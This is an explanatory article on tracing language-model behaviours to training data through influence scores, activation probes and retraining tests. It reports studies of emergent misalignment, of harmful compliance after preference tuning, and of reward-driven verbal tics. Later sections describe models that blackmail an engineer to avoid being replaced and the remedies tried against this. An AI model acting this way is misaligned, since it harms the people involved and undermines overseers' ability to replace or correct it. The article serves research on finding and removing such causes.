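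For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. K-FAC handles each layer of the network separately. It approximates that layer's part of the Hessian as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one calculated from the signals entering the layer and the other from the gradients at its output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this means storing about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. EK-FAC also corrects K-FAC's estimate of how large the curvature is in each direction, which takes another pass through the training data. The option that needs the least computation is to ignore curvature and compare the gradient of each example with the gradient of the behaviour.

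Besides these approximations, the score relies on assumptions that real networks violate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum, and that the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the derivation fails. The usual fixes change what the score estimates. The true effect of removing one example, which the score is meant to estimate, also varies between training runs because of randomness.

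### Checking influence scores against known answers

Sindlinger and colleagues tested the scores on small models where they knew which training sentences mattered. They trained one model on up to 5.6 billion tokens and another on the same text without a particular grammatical construction. They took test sentences that only the first model handled correctly and checked whether the ten training sentences with the highest scores contained the construction. The best influence method reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where BM25 reached 100%. For facts about the world, the influence methods reached at most 35%.

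The rankings compared each correct sentence with an incorrect version that differed only in the construction. The scores were much less useful for reflexives without that comparison. An auditor of the tutor should therefore compare a despondent reply with a calm reply to the same student. Otherwise, the top examples may be more related to fractions than to despair.

The scores can be right even when the percentages are low, because many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Filtering out the sentences about a fact often failed to remove the model's knowledge of it, which also suggests that models learn partly from indirect evidence. If the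 same is true of despondency, the highest-scoring examples for the tutor might include characters in novels who give up after a failure, but no assistants.

### Comparing activations in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, to the model's preference data. Before preference tuning, the model almost always refused the harmful requests in the tests. Afterwards, it still refused them when they came alone, but complied about 7.6% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The researchers collected 100 replies to each of 120 such prompts.

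Their method compares activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. For a prompt that produced a refusal before tuning and compliance afterwards, they ran both replies through the earlier version of the model. They averaged the activations over each reply and subtracted one average from the other:

v = average activation for the compliant reply − average activation for the refusal

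They did the same for each pair of responses in the preference data:

d = average activation for the preferred response − average activation for the rejected response

The score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between v and d, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Xiao and Aranguri averaged v over 150 prompts that showed the behaviour. When they added v to the activations of the earlier version, its compliance with the combined requests rose from 0 to as much as 29%, while requests without the extra instruction were hardly affected. This means v captured something specific to the behaviour.

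The highest-scoring pairs were plausibly connected to the behaviour. According to the web version of the study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, they contained harmful requests, often with detailed instructions on tone or format, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. One request was for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The developers had collected responses from 20 models and used GPT-4o to grade them, and it had evidently sometimes given higher grades to responses that complied.

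Xiao and Aranguri then removed the highest-scoring pairs from the 378,341 in the dataset and repeated the preference tuning. They compared their ranking with rankings from a judge that rated each response's toxicity and from LESS, a gradient-based method. With no pairs removed, the rate of harmful replies was 7.63%.

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking all pairs |
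|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | |
| Language model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | $500 |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | $320 |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | $30 |

All three methods identified pairs that contributed to the behaviour, but which did best depends on how many pairs the researchers removed. The results for random removal differ by 1.5 percentage points, a rough sign of how much the rate can vary when the ranking has no effect, so the small differences between methods at 12,000 pairs mean little. The $30 also excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which the gradient method used too. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri took 8,000 requests and generated 100 replies to each from each version of the model, both with and without the added instruction, for a total of 3.2 million replies. That is about four times as many responses as the judge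 had to rate to rank the dataset.

Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs lowered the rate to 1.66%, a larger effect than removing them. But swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, so part of the improvement probably came from weakening the preference data in general. The researchers also used the rankings to identify which of the 20 source models had contributed most to the behaviour. Removing every pair containing a response from one of the worst four lowered the rate to 1.17% with the best ranking.

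Ideally, a developer would discover such a behaviour without knowing what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri grouped ordinary user prompts and training pairs by vector similarity, and one group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. Only some of these requests had the extra formatting instruction. Goodfire does not claim that this grouping alone would have identified the instruction's role.

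### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model learns a narrow kind of bad conduct in training and then behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when a model they had fine-tuned on insecure code went on to advocate enslaving humans, as *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The training examples responsible are hard for an auditor to find because they can concern entirely different subjects from the resulting behaviour.

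In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world. About 45% of its answers were misaligned. They then scored each training example's influence by comparing misaligned answers with better answers to the same questions, and trained again without some of the examples. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth made hardly any difference. Each result came from 12 training runs.

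Removing the fifth of the examples that a harmfulness classifier rated highest had no significant effect, so the examples that looked worst were not the most important. Influence scores performed better here than the theory requires, since their derivation does not guarantee that a ranking will hold after so many examples are removed. Scores that ignored curvature did almost as well as EK-FAC, although in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on pretraining data, such scores did consistently worse than the alternatives.

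Still, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment in place. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as training on the whole dataset, so many different subsets could each have caused it. An auditor who removes a few hundred examples and sees no change cannot conclude that they were harmless, since the remaining examples may be enough to cause the misalignment on their own.

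The ranking also depended on the model. Scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career or educational advice. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an example has the same influence on different models. Paulo and colleagues also could not explain why some examples had more influence. Overconfidence and obvious wrongness were only moderately correlated with the scores.

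Vetter and colleagues looked earlier in training, for web pages that might have first taught models about harmful characters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that often correspond to a recognisable kind of text. Some features became more active after models were trained on harmful advice. Strengthening one of these features in a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned only on good advice made 62% of its answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made at most 35% misaligned.

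They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated such features. The top documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic political blogs. The documents came from a public dataset that is probably similar to the models' pretraining data, which the developers have not released.

Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even after Vetter and colleagues cleaned them and added a suitable question before each one. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.42%, with fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced a rate of 3.96% under the same conditions. So the content of the documents mattered, but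 so did the question-and-answer format or the model-written style.

Vetter and colleagues describe their attribution as correlational. A document can strongly activate a feature without having helped to create it, just as a person can recognise the villain in a film they have never seen. Fine-tuning on the documents did not cause misalignment, but they could still have contributed to it during pretraining, which could affect a model differently from later training to imitate them. To find out, researchers would have to repeat some of the pretraining without the documents.

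### Disagreement between methods

An auditor might have more confidence in the result if several methods ranked the same examples highly. Schoenegger and Roth's comparison suggests that methods will not often agree in this way. They used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, a test in which guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information, such as gradients. When the kinds differed, it exceeded 65% only between text search and embeddings.

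The comparison does not show which methods are right, and two methods can agree because both respond to the same irrelevant feature. A single method's scores may also poorly predict the effects of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of filtering or reweighting the data. A high score is therefore a reason to read an example and test it.

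### Scoring a reply late in a conversation

All the behaviours traced above appear in single replies. Murray and colleagues deliberately studied only this kind, and they note that conversations with many turns can go wrong in far more ways. When a behaviour depends on interaction, an auditor must also decide which reply to score.

In the made-up example of the despondent tutor, a student rejects every answer. The chance of a despondent reply is 0.1 after a calm reply and 0.8 after a despondent one. By turn 40, about a third of the tutor's replies are despondent, and four in five of those follow another despondent reply. An influence score for a reply that follows a despondent one is calculated with the despondent history held fixed, so it identifies the training examples that affect the 0.8 chance of another despondent reply.

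Suppose that other examples taught the tutor to follow a calm reply with a despondent one, and that removing them would lower the probability of this switch from 0.1 to 0.05. The share of despondent replies at turn 40 would then fall from 33% to 20%. Yet these examples could have scores close to zero, because their effect came many turns earlier, when the tutor's replies first became despondent. Scoring the reply to a fresh question would miss them too, since no rejection has happened by then. To detect their effect, an auditor would have to score the earlier replies in the conversation as well as the last one.

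## Testing suspected data by retraining the model

An auditor who has ranked the maths tutor's training examples might find 500 highly ranked dialogues in which an assistant gives up after a correction. At this point, the auditor only suspects that these dialogues cause the tutor's behaviour. In a retraining test, researchers change the suspected data, retrain the model from the same starting point and measure whether the behaviour changes.

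### Removal, replacement and adding back

| Change to the data | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 500 dialogues | Does the behaviour depend on them, given everything else in the dataset? |
| Keep the students' messages but replace the assistant's responses with calm ones | Does the behaviour depend on how the assistant responds to these messages? |
| Add the 500 dialogues to a dataset that does not produce the behaviour | Are they enough to produce it there? |

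Removing the suspected dialogues can leave the behaviour unchanged even if they taught it, because other examples may teach it too. Adding them back can produce the behaviour even if the original model learned it elsewhere. Replacing their responses with calm ones keeps the prompts and the size of the dataset the same, but it also gives the model new conduct to imitate, so a positive result partly reflects what the calm responses taught.

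Let B(D) be the rate at which a model trained on dataset D shows the behaviour, and let S be the suspected examples. The obvious measure of their effect is B(D) − B(D without S). But training on less data can change a model whichever examples are missing, so researchers should also remove a random set R of the same size. The benefit of having chosen S is then

B(D without R) − B(D without S)

At a minimum, researchers who remove suspected data should compare the result with removing a random set of the same size, and those who add it back should compare the result with adding a random set of that size. A single random set isn't enough to measure how much results vary between training runs. Paulo and colleagues, who filtered bad career advice, trained each version with four initialisations and three orderings of the data. They also repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the original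 number of training steps, which made almost no difference to their results. Researchers should also check the model's other abilities, because a filter that damages the model in general may appear to have removed one behaviour.

### Filtering OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested whether removing suspected training data changes an assistant's ordinary habits. They fine-tuned the mid-trained OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's SFT data. To save computation, they trained a rank-64 adapter instead of the original weights. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes each layer through a pair of narrow matrices.

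They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. For each behaviour, they wrote 100 test questions and a scoring rule for a judge model. They ranked all training examples using a language model judge, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's activations), activation comparisons and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25% of a ranking, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of removing examples at random.

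For most behaviours, the rankings did little or no better than chance, particularly at 10%. Few examples could have directly taught the model to validate feelings, since only about 0.2% of them (roughly 50) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings". Yet removing 2,500 examples did not make the model tell users their feelings were valid any less often. For presenting both sides, the researchers also removed increasingly large portions of the data. The behaviour declined, but it declined just as much when they chose the examples at random.

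One filter seemed to work on ethical frameworks, but the retrained model also scored like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviours, so this training run had probably failed to produce an assistant.

The real exception was refusal, for which the judge and the probe both found examples whose removal made refusals less common. Rosser and Lee also trained the model on coding problems alone, which did not increase refusals, and then added the top-ranked 25% of examples for refusal. Refusals returned, at a higher rate than in the model trained without the top 10%. Together, the removal and adding-back results are good evidence that these examples taught the model to refuse.

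Most of the other behaviours appeared even when the model was trained only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems, although the tendencies to use bold formatting and validate feelings were weaker. A liberal lean can therefore emerge from fine-tuning on data with almost no political content. An auditor who traced the lean to political dialogues in the full dataset might be right that they encourage it, but the lean can appear without them.

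Bold text should be the easiest case to test, because a program can find every instance. Rosser and Lee deleted the double asterisks that mark bold text from the training data and kept the words. The retrained model used bold in as large a share of its answers as before. A reader disputed this result after attempting a quick replication. He understood the original test to have changed only the coding data, and reported that removing the asterisks from the right data did reduce bold text. He also found bold text in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original study, which would mean that fine-tuning accounts for much less of the bold text. He may have used different questions, and he warned that his replication might contain mistakes, so the result remains uncertain.

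### A behaviour with a known source

Bad rankings could explain the failures. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

| Ranking | Risky examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
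| Nothing removed | | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC reduced misalignment by 6.6 percentage points, or about a third, but the random control accounts for 4.8 of those points. The activation method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment. This suggests that some risky examples mattered more than others, unless the difference is variation between training runs.

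The test shows that several of the rankings can identify a cause when the dataset contains one. But the test is easy, because half of the dataset was responsible and anyone who read the financial advice could see that it was bad. Judges do well under these conditions. A harmfulness classifier was of little use to Paulo and colleagues when every example was bad advice, but it filtered the data effectively once they made half of the advice good.

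### Taught in fine-tuning or already present

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the persistent behaviours. Fine-tuning may produce them through small effects spread across the whole dataset, or the mid-trained model may already have learned them as part of an assistant persona that almost any assistant data will bring out.

OLMo 3's training history supports the second explanation. Its developers included the Tülu 3 dataset in mid-training and reused parts of it for SFT. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 14.5% of the time, so some of the apparent change in its character came from getting better at staying in role. When Rosser and Lee began the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only its usable answers, its results moved closer to the fine-tuned model's on every behaviour, and for some the difference disappeared.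 They also took replies by OLMo 3's official SFT model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue. The mid-trained model often showed the behaviour too. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning does appear to have taught.

Validating feelings is the hardest result to explain, because fine-tuning taught it, yet few examples contain it and removing the highest-ranked examples made no difference. The starting model may partly explain this. When the researchers started with the model from before mid-training and trained it for four times as long, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10%. In this setup, training only on a narrow subject also reproduced the assistant behaviours less fully than in the earlier runs.

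Another commenter thought the persona explanation could account for why filtering failed, if the features that evoke a persona are spread through the text in ways nobody can interpret. One of the researchers replied that, in a similar case from other work, a real expert might have spotted a slight slant in every document. The difference matters in practice because a better reader could eventually filter out a slight slant, but might never identify a persona's uninterpretable traces.

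The study also imitated OLMo 3's training on a small scale, with a dataset about 1% of the size of the full one. Its fine-tuned model gave usable assistant answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official SFT model. The tests used single questions instead of long conversations, so they do not show whether filtering would change a behaviour that depends on interaction.

### When removal works

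Some readers found the post's title too broad, and the researchers agreed that their results don't apply to pretraining, where removing data can be very effective. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from pretraining data and greatly weakened the models' medical abilities, with larger effects in larger models. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. A model can hardly learn medical details from data that lacks them, but it can learn to sound sympathetic or balanced from many kinds of text.

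Filtering can work in fine-tuning too. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's SFT data by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe responses from another dataset. They removed the top 20% and fine-tuned three small models on the rest, with three random seeds for each. They then tested the models with an automated attack that attaches an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

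| Model | Attack success with all data | After removal by a language model judge | After removal by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Removing examples selected by gradients also worked better than removing random ones, and the models' other abilities mostly stayed about the same. The judge was nearly useless here, although it had been the best method in Rosser and Lee's planted test. Much of the data that weakened these models' safety apparently looked harmless. The removed examples often contained failed attempts to run code, or arithmetic told as a story, but Reddy and colleagues stress that they have not shown either feature to be a cause. Someone could test whether failed code is a cause by removing only the examples that contain it and retraining.

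These results fit Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal was easier to filter than the other behaviours. They also include some evidence from interaction. Reddy and colleagues used a second attack that starts with innocent questions, approaches the harmful request over several turns and rewrites its questions after a refusal. This attack succeeded least often against the models trained on the gradient-filtered data. But most of the vulnerability to the first attack remained, so the removed examples were at most a partial explanation.

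### Comparing the Gemini and OLMo pipelines

Google DeepMind had a reason to suspect Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data in particular. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the company gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT. The resulting models behaved much like the production versions across a range of safety tests, which suggests that later stages such as RL contributed little to these behaviours. The company cautions that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

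In a follow-up study, Google DeepMind investigated why filtering SFT data often fails to remove such traits. It studied three that Gemini has after SFT and OLMo lacks:

- In date confusion, the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has it summarise documents dated from that year.
- In blackmail, the model uses compromising information as leverage in a contrived workplace scenario.
- In negative emotion, the model expresses distress as a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

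The study began with seven possible reasons why filtering failed. The filter might miss mild examples of a trait. The responses might transmit a trait through subliminal learning, in which the training text seems unrelated to the trait. The data might evoke a persona that has the trait, either one learned in pretraining or one inferred from the SFT data. The SFT prompts might contain too little information about how to behave in the test, or some of them might have strange effects regardless of the responses. Lastly, pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would change it.

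To narrow these down, Google DeepMind exchanged parts of Gemini's training process for parts of OLMo's. It paired 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data with four sets of responses. One set was OLMo's own training data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Google DeepMind then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. All four runs used the same prompts and starting model, so any consistent difference had to come from the responses.

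Date confusion and blackmail appeared when the student model learned from Gemini's responses but not when it learned from OLMo's, so pretraining had not determined either trait. With the new sets of responses, students also tended to score higher on a trait when their teachers did, although they showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers. OLMo almost never recognised the opportunity for blackmail, so inability may explain why it did not blackmail. This matters less for the comparison between students, because the Gemini model trained on OLMo's responses blackmailed least even when it recognised the opportunity.

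The researchers first trained on random mixtures of Gemini and OLMo responses to get an indication of how the cause was distributed. Date confusion increased smoothly as the share of Gemini responses grew, while blackmail was noisier and seemed to need fewer of them. They then tested the 734 prompts for which either model's response mentioned a date, for date confusion, and the 540 for which either response involved role-play, for blackmail. Replacing only Gemini's responses to these prompts with OLMo's removed the trait, and using Gemini's responses for these prompts alone, with OLMo's for the rest, produced it. But dropping the prompts from the Gemini data barely changed the trait.

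Almost every other group of prompts tested also affected how often the model blackmailed. Using Gemini's responses to just 89 safety prompts that one of the models had refused increased blackmail. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily takes on roles, and that many kinds of Gemini response can teach this readiness. Date confusion depended more narrowly on the prompts about dates.

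*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced the main contrast with public models. Gemma 4 31B answered 20,000 prompts, and a Nemotron model was trained on its responses. The student's rate of blackmail rose from about 5% to 25.8%. When the 844 role-play prompts were left out of training, the rate was 26.2%. When a Qwen model that rarely blackmails rewrote the responses to those prompts, the rate fell to 8.7%. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma's responses almost never blackmailed, so the transfer did not happen with every student.

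### How redundancy defeats removal

The responses to 734 prompts can determine whether a trait appears, even though deleting both the prompts and the responses has no effect. A simple invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a language model's behaviour with dated documents depends 90% on training examples that mention dates and 10% on all the others, or entirely on the others if no example mentions a date. Suppose also that Gemini's responses push the rate of date confusion towards 50% when they mention dates and towards 40% when they don't, while OLMo's responses push it towards zero.

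| Responses to date prompts | Responses to other prompts | Date confusion in the invented model | Google DeepMind's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 49% | Present |
| Dropped | Gemini | 40% | Almost unchanged |
| OLMo | Gemini | 4% | Absent |
| Gemini | OLMo | 45% | Present |
| Dropped | OLMo | 0% | Still absent |

Without the date examples, the language model generalises from the rest of Gemini's responses. Replacing the examples gives it evidence for different behaviour. The invented model's numbers were chosen to fit the results, so it illustrates redundancy but does not show what the other responses contain. Google DeepMind does not know whether those responses include mild versions of the trait or signs of a broader persona.

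Redundancy also makes it misleading to test groups of examples one at a time. If dialogues and novels in the tutor's data could each teach despondency alone, removing only one would change nothing, but removing both would eliminate the behaviour. An auditor who added up the effects of the separate removals would wrongly conclude that neither source contributed. The bad advice that Paulo and colleagues used was redundant in this way, because a small random sample misaligned the model about as much as the whole dataset.

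In the extreme case, a filter has almost nothing to remove. Conmy trained a Llama base model on Qwen's responses to the same 20,000 prompts, then tested whether it would deny documented facts about subjects the Chinese government censors. A classifier found only four training examples that touched on China. With those removed, the model still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with about 1% before the training. Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. With honest answers written by Gemma, the denial rate fell to about 5%, and with Qwen's answers it rose to 48%. Adding honest answers was an effective remedy, but it did not identify which of Qwen's ordinary responses had taught the model to deny the facts.

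### Negative emotion under repeated correction

Of the three traits Google DeepMind studied, negative emotion is the most clearly interactive. The test for it follows the one Soligo and colleagues designed for Gemma. Negative emotion fell when Gemini trained on OLMo's prompts instead of its own SFT data, but which model had written the responses to those prompts made little difference. These results differed from those for date confusion and blackmail.

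The pretrained model also seemed to matter. OLMo showed significantly less negative emotion after training on its own SFT data than Gemini did after training on the same kind of data. This is compatible with Soligo and colleagues' finding of similar distress levels in base models. Gemini and Gemma are different models, and base models that write similar text may still respond differently to fine-tuning.

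Google DeepMind tentatively concluded that the trait comes from something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts. The prompts may give too little guidance on how to respond to repeated correction, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining. Or they may provoke frustrated responses, which the model learns to imitate. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because moving to OLMo's prompts also changed the responses. An obvious next step is to keep Gemini's prompts and replace the responses. Google DeepMind had not yet tried this for any trait, and it did not trace the source of negative emotion further.

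Conmy's results suggest that the teacher can matter more than this. He trained a Qwen base model on responses from Gemma 3 27B, again using prompts like those in OLMo's SFT data. A judge first removed every example with any detectable negative emotion, which was 1,011 of the 20,000. The student still averaged 0.68 out of 10 under repeated rejection. Combining several passes of the judge nearly doubled the number of examples removed but lowered the average only to 0.63. Both scores were well above that of a student trained on Llama's responses. However, the Gemma-trained student showed much less distress than Gemma itself, and most of its emotional replies scored only 1 or 2.

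Conmy also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the student had learned it was Gemma and behaved according to Gemma's reputation, but it expressed just as much distress when trained without any responses that mentioned Google or its models. The second was that longer replies left more room for emotional language, but the difference from the Llama-trained student remained after he adjusted for length.

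Conmy and Google DeepMind may disagree because they chose different teachers. Conmy compared Gemma 3 27B, which is unusually prone to distress, with a much calmer model. Google DeepMind used other teachers and started from a Gemini model that might already have been prone to distress. A direct test would train both students on responses from both sets of teachers.

Retraining tests are also harder to interpret when the trait is interactive. A retrained model writes different early replies, so by the eighth turn it is also responding to a different history. Suppose the removed data had affected only the tutor's switch from calm to despondent replies. Removing it would make despondency less common over whole conversations, but if researchers gave both versions of the tutor the same history, ending in a despondent reply, they would find no difference in the next reply.

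*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* compares Gemma 3 27B with a version fine-tuned on the model's own calmly narrated solutions. The fine-tuned version showed less frustration even when both received identical conversation histories, so its calmer early replies cannot explain the difference. The fine-tuning must also have changed how the model responds to a history of rejection.

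## Looking beyond examples to rewards, gaps and model-written data

A retraining test works only if someone has picked out the right examples to change, and for the despondent tutor there may be none to pick out. A reward for modest-sounding replies could have trained it to belittle itself, even without despondent dialogues in its training data. Its developer might never have trained it to handle repeated corrections. Or an earlier, equally despondent tutor might have generated its training dialogues, and these could still look ordinary. An auditor who searches for examples of despair can miss all of these causes.

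### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit to a reward. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked at where they appeared.

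ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) asking for playful language. This setting produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The system prompt partly explains this difference, but it doesn't explain why the habit grew from one model version to the next.

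OpenAI suspected RL, so it used its coding agent, Codex, to examine responses the model had written during RL. Codex compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A difference in subject matter cannot explain the higher scores, because the comparison was within tasks.

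Even a slight preference in a reward can have a large effect. In a common form of RL for chatbots, a penalty of strength β discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. If a feature adds Δ to a response's reward, whatever else the response contains, the best policy under that penalty changes the odds of the feature as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

With made-up values of 0.1 for Δ and 0.05 for β, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a word that appeared in one response in 1,000 would appear in about seven. The prompts don't need to mention goblins, because the reward can reinforce the word as long as the model occasionally writes it.

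A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy setting, although OpenAI had applied the reward only within it. The company tracked the habit during training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. For instance, if the share of Nerdy responses mentioning goblins tripled from 3% to 9%, the share of other responses mentioning them might also triple, from 0.1% to 0.3%. This can happen because the same weights produce both kinds of response, so training that makes a word more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others.

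Reusing model-written text can spread a habit further. Developers often use a model's rollouts as examples for SFT. If some of these mention goblins, SFT makes the model more likely to use the word, and its next rollouts mention goblins more often. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

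An ordinary dataset audit of GPT-5.5 would also have found these examples, and removing them might have made the word "goblin" less common. But if the reward had stayed in place, it would have kept favouring the word in later rollouts.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. GPT-5.5 never had this setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Retiring the setting removed a trigger for the habit but couldn't undo what a model had already learned. The habit persisted across model versions, but unlike the spiritual attractor, it was visible in single replies and so didn't depend on interaction.

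There is good evidence that the reward contributed, but OpenAI does not report a retraining test that would measure how much. It removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data in the same fix, so a later decline in goblin mentions would not show which change mattered more. The parallel growth in mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt could also have come from some other part of training that encouraged goblins everywhere.

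To audit a reward this way, a developer needs the saved rollouts, their scores and checkpoints from different points in training. For the tutor, the auditor could collect pairs of replies to the same correction, one self-critical and one matter-of-fact, and check which one the reward scores higher. Some pairs should come from late in a conversation, because a reward that scores both replies equally after one correction may score the self-critical one higher after five.

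### Blackmail and missing safety training

In some cases the training data may lack something the model needed. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving it access to a fictional company's email (Fortune, 2025). The emails showed that another AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most of these scenarios, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the original study of such behaviour across several developers' models, reports no evidence of it in real use.

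Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good conduct might have encouraged it by accident, or the model might have generalised badly from the rest of its training. The training in good conduct might also have had gaps, so that the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI would act in such a story. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. Most of the training in good conduct for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of tool use. This had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat.

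Researchers tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests of misconduct (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). They started with the most direct remedy. They wrote scenarios much like the tests, in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not use the unethical method. Fine-tuning on these transcripts lowered the average rate of misconduct across the three tests from 22% to 15%.

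They then generated new responses to the scenarios with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved properly in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new ones. Training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

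A different intervention came before chat training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail. After ordinary chat training, the model blackmailed in 19% of tests, compared with 65% without the documents and stories.

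### What the remedies reveal about the cause

These results show that Anthropic can reduce blackmail in several ways, but they are weaker evidence about why it occurred. One of the best remedies was training on chats without tools, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, which had lowered the misconduct rate to about 1%. If chats alone could teach the model to behave properly with tools, the lack of tool use in the earlier chats may not have been the important gap. They may instead have contained too little reasoning about hard choices.

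Kutasov and colleagues tested the role of tools more directly. They took RL tasks in which users made harmful requests and added descriptions of tools that the model had no reason to use. Scores on the misconduct tests then improved somewhat faster during training. But the researchers also made the system prompts more varied and complex, so we can't attribute the faster improvement to the tools alone. A cleaner test would add safety examples with tools to one model copy's training and an equal number of chat-only examples to another's, while keeping the system prompts equally varied.

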